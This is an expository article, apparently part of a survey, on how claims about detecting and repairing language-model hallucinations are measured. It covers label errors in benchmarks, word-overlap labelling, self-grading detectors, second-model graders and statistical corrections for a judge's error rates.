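Annotators overlook errors even in a benchmark that labels every response. In *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators rechecked 408 responses from RAGTruth, and the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard, but a tenfold change is too large to ignore. Under the old labels, a detector's correct flag on one of the unmarked errors counted as a false alarm.

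Missing labels make precision look too low. They can also make recall look too high if annotators overlook the same errors that detectors tend to miss.

Yu and colleagues relabelled most of the RAGTruth test set. A language model's labels differed from the original ones on 1,546 of the 2,675 responses, and two of the researchers reviewed those responses. The number of responses labelled as hallucinated rose by a factor of about 1.68. On the new labels, the detector LettuceDetect had a precision of 0.91 but a recall of only 0.55.

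The researchers inspected 70 of the other 1,129 labels, found more than 98% of them correct, and left all 1,129 unchanged. At most one of the 70 was therefore wrong, but even one mistake in 70 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 8%, or about 87 wrong labels among the 1,129.

Labels from a model can err in the other direction. For *LEMON* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model marked hallucinations in new responses to RAGTruth prompts. The researchers audited 220 of the marked spans and found that the model mostly flagged too much and rarely missed a clear error. Human annotators also make mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which used long source documents, individual annotators were about 77% accurate at the end of their training, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed.

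### Labels from word overlap

Many studies of question answering have labelled answers automatically by comparing their words with those of a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and combines the two results into an F1 score. Researchers often treat an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

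Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and a model replies, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." One of the reply's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. If the reference were that full sentence instead, the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would score 0.83 and count as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this rule with human judgement on 200 answers from a Mistral model. The rule caught 95.7% of the answers that people judged wrong, but its precision was only 40.1%, so most of the answers it labelled hallucinated were right. A GPT-4o-mini judge had the same recall and a precision of 73.6%. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these rates do not apply to ordinary answers. One passage in the paper contradicts these results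 by saying that ROUGE has high precision and misses many errors.

The researchers then scored several detectors against both kinds of label. These are the AUROCs for Mistral's answers to real search queries:

| Detector | Word-overlap labels | Model-judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

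Semantic entropy moves from last to first in this table. The paper reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but it calculates this by dividing the change by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. The distortion also depended on the model. With Llama, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed.

Answer length explains much of the distortion. A long answer gets a low ROUGE score even if it is correct, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below 0.3. Some detectors also respond to length. Eigenscore's output, for example, had a correlation of 0.89 with the length of Mistral's answers. Such a detector can agree with the labels without recognising false statements. Repeating the sentences in each answer four times, which added no information, raised AUROC on the search queries from 0.852 to 0.964.

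Length is also a real sign of error, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Under the model judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 with Llama, not far below semantic entropy's 0.77. A new detector should therefore at least outperform word count.

Some papers have since switched to model judges, including the detector paper *CHORD* (2026), which cites this problem. But papers still disagree about how to label a reply such as "I don't know". *CHORD* groups it with correct answers, while *The Illusion of Progress* groups it with hallucinations. The choice matters because detectors flag expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors, as Kim and colleagues found. It also affects the measured gain from any repair that replaces a false claim with "I don't know".

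### When the detector grades its own repairs

Suppose a text has 100 hallucinations, a detector with a recall of 0.6 flags 60 of them, and a corrector deletes those 60. If the same detector then checks the edited text, it flags nothing, and the system appears to have removed 100% of the hallucinations. The true reduction is 60%, because the 40 that the detector missed are still there.

A detector with a recall of 0.1 would also report a 100% reduction, so this test doesn't distinguish good detectors from bad ones. The problem is worst in systems that keep revising until the detector raises no flag, because their final score is always perfect.

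A similar problem arises when an operator relies on a single judge to monitor a system. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found only about a fifth of the error patterns in conversations with agents that handle transactions. The paper argues that when such a judge reports no errors, the true error rate could be anything until people check independently. The judge may catch all errors of one kind and none of another, and then a long run without flags is no evidence about the second kind. Such a run would still be reassuring if the judge caught a random fifth of all errors.

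### Using a second model as the grader

Grading with a different model helps if that model can find errors the first one missed. In the next table, the detector again catches 60 of 100 errors and the corrector deletes them. The second model catches 80 of the original 100 errors in every row, but not always the same 80.

| Errors that the second model catches | Count before | Count after | Reported reduction |
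| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 of the 60 flagged and 32 of the 40 missed | 80 | 32 | 60% |
| All 60 flagged and 20 of the 40 missed | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| 40 of the 60 flagged and all 40 missed | 80 | 40 | 50% |

The reported reduction is accurate only in the first row, where the second model is equally good at finding both groups. If the two models tend to miss the same errors, as in the second row, the gain looks larger than it is. An overall recall of 80% on a benchmark would not show which row applies. To find out, people have to label some of the text that the first detector left unflagged and check how many of the errors they find are also caught by the second model.

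Two models can make the same mistakes even if different companies trained them. They may have learned the same popular misconception or check claims against the same incomplete documents.

### The two-pass measurement in MAM-AI

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) used two models in sequence to evaluate a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs offline on an Android device. To choose its model, Ren gave several candidates 2,989 questions, each with the relevant guideline passages, and measured how often their answers went beyond those passages or contradicted them.

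A detector called Lynx-70B first marked each answer as passing or failing. Its precision was only 0.36 to 0.57, because it also failed incomplete answers and refusals. GPT-5 then sorted every failed answer by cause. With the original prompt, the failures of Gemma 4, the model Ren chose, included 51 contradictions, 28 unsupported additions, 63 omissions and 27 refusals. Only the contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations, for a rate of 2.6%. Counting all four kinds would have given 5.7%.

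The second pass can't recover anything Lynx missed, so Ren also had GPT-5 check 50 of the passed answers for each combination of model and prompt, and scaled up the results.

| Model and prompt | Confirmed among failed answers | After adding estimated misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4, original prompt | 2.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 3n, original prompt | 6.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 4, fullest prompt | 3.6% | 53.9% |
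| Gemma 3n, fullest prompt | 6.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, fullest prompt | 1.0% | 96.0% |

Ren relies on the lower rates and gives a good reason to distrust the higher ones. GPT-5 compared each answer with only three passages, so it counted sound medical advice as unsupported if those passages didn't mention it. Longer responses contain more of this advice, and the large Qwen model wrote the longest answers.

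But the same rule applied to the answers that Lynx marked as failing, where unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. If the rule is right, Lynx caught between 1% and 23% of the hallucinations, depending on the model and prompt, even though Ren chose it for its high recall. If the rule is too strict, some of the confirmed hallucinations may also be harmless additions. The lower rates are best read as counts of what Lynx found and GPT-5 confirmed.

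This also weakens the comparison between models. Among failed answers, Gemma 3n had about twice as many confirmed hallucinations as Gemma 4 with every prompt. Ren writes that Gemma 3n remains worse in every case after adding the estimated misses, but the published figures show Gemma 4 doing worse with the fullest prompt. A difference of seven points could easily be due to chance in samples of 50. Someone would have to read a larger sample of the passed answers to settle this. A clinician would be preferable because they could judge which additions were sound.

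Ren also argues that the evaluation has no shared blind spot, because GPT-5 comes from a different model family than Lynx and the models under test. This makes GPT-5's verdicts on failed answers more credible, but it does not help with the answers that Lynx passed, because GPT-5 did not check most of them.

### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

If people have measured how often a judge is wrong, they can correct its results. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity (its recall) and its specificity (the share of sound items that it labels sound, or one minus its false-alarm rate).

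A single figure for agreement with people is not enough to evaluate a judge. Ren also compared judges with physicians on whether medical answers met certain criteria. A rule that labeled every criterion "met" agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5. But the rule found none of the unmet criteria, while GPT-5 found 81.9%.

The rate that a judge observes combines its correct flags with its false alarms:

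Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

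Suppose a repair halves the share of hallucinated answers from 30% to 15%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

| | Before repair | After repair | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Correct flags | 24% | 12% | |
| False alarms | 7% | 8.5% | |
| Observed rate | 31% | 20.5% | 34% |

The judge's first reading is almost exactly right, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. After the repair there are fewer errors to miss and more sound answers to flag by mistake, so the observed rate is too high. The correction recovers the true rates:

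(0.31 + 0.9 − 1)/0.7 = 0.30

(0.205 + 0.9 − 1)/0.7 = 0.15

The two calculations have the same denominator, which cancels out of the percentage reduction. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the reduction therefore depends on the judge's specificity but not its sensitivity. A judge that misses many errors but raises no false alarms would give the right percentage.

But specificity has to be measured accurately, because the same observed rates would imply a reduction of 40% if it were 0.95 and 66% if it were 0.85. Testing the judge on about 140 sound answers would leave roughly that much uncertainty about the specificity.

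With so many human labels, it may be better to skip the judge and have people grade a random sample of the final answers. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this for the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 15%, both must be about 0.91 or higher by their formula. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

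### When rewriting changes the judge's error rates

The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate before and after the repair. Rewriting can break that assumption by making errors harder to spot, for example by replacing an absurd date with a plausible wrong one.

Suppose the repair achieves nothing, so the true rate remains 30%, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because the remaining errors look more convincing. The observed rate falls from 31% to 22%, an apparent reduction of 29%. Applying the old sensitivity gives a corrected rate of 17%, an apparent reduction of 43% from 30%, so the correction makes the overestimate worse.

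Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with a different remedy, asking models to reason step by step before answering. On a set of science questions, this raised a Llama model's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the AUROC for detecting its wrong answers from token probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. In one example, a model wrongly said, both with and without reasoning, that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer. A detector gave the error a high hallucination score without the reasoning but only an average score with it. This is indirect evidence about judges that read finished text, because many of the detectors tested used the model's internal signals or its stated confidence.

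Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly the correction can fail when one judge grades two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, but the correction used the same error rates for both models. The corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49), while the uncorrected scores put it 13 points behind. Comparing text before and after a repair carries the same risk.

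The remedy is to have people label random samples of both the original and the repaired text, then measure the judge's error rates separately on each. This doubles the labelling and can still give a very wide interval when the judge is poor. In the biology test, correcting the two separately left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose people find hallucinations in 16% of 200 repaired answers. The judge flags 21% of those 200 and 20.5% of all repaired answers, which suggests the sample contained slightly more errors than the full set. Subtracting the half-point difference from 16% gives an estimate of 15.5% for all repaired answers. The version Fiedler tested also shrinks this adjustment when the judge is unreliable. That version correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, though by about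 15 points instead of 4.8.

### What a report of a gain should state

To check a claimed reduction in hallucinations, a reader needs the following information:

- What counts as a hallucination, what evidence the graders used, and how they treated hedges, retractions and empty answers.
- The number of hallucinations before and after the repair, in the same unit, along with the total number of claims or answers each time.
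- The detector's precision and recall on the text that the system repaired, including how many unflagged items people checked and how they chose them.
- How many flagged errors the corrector resolved and how many sound statements it damaged, as counts as well as percentages.
- How much correct content survived, and how many questions still received a useful answer.
- Who or what graded the result, and whether the same model also raised the flags, chose the repairs or labelled the detector's training data.
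- The grader's sensitivity and specificity, measured against human labels on both the original and the repaired text, with the number of labels behind each figure.
- A confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers a model for this. To estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, the researchers resampled both the papers and their judge's measured error rates 10,000 times.

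If the grader's error rates are poor or differ between the two texts, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
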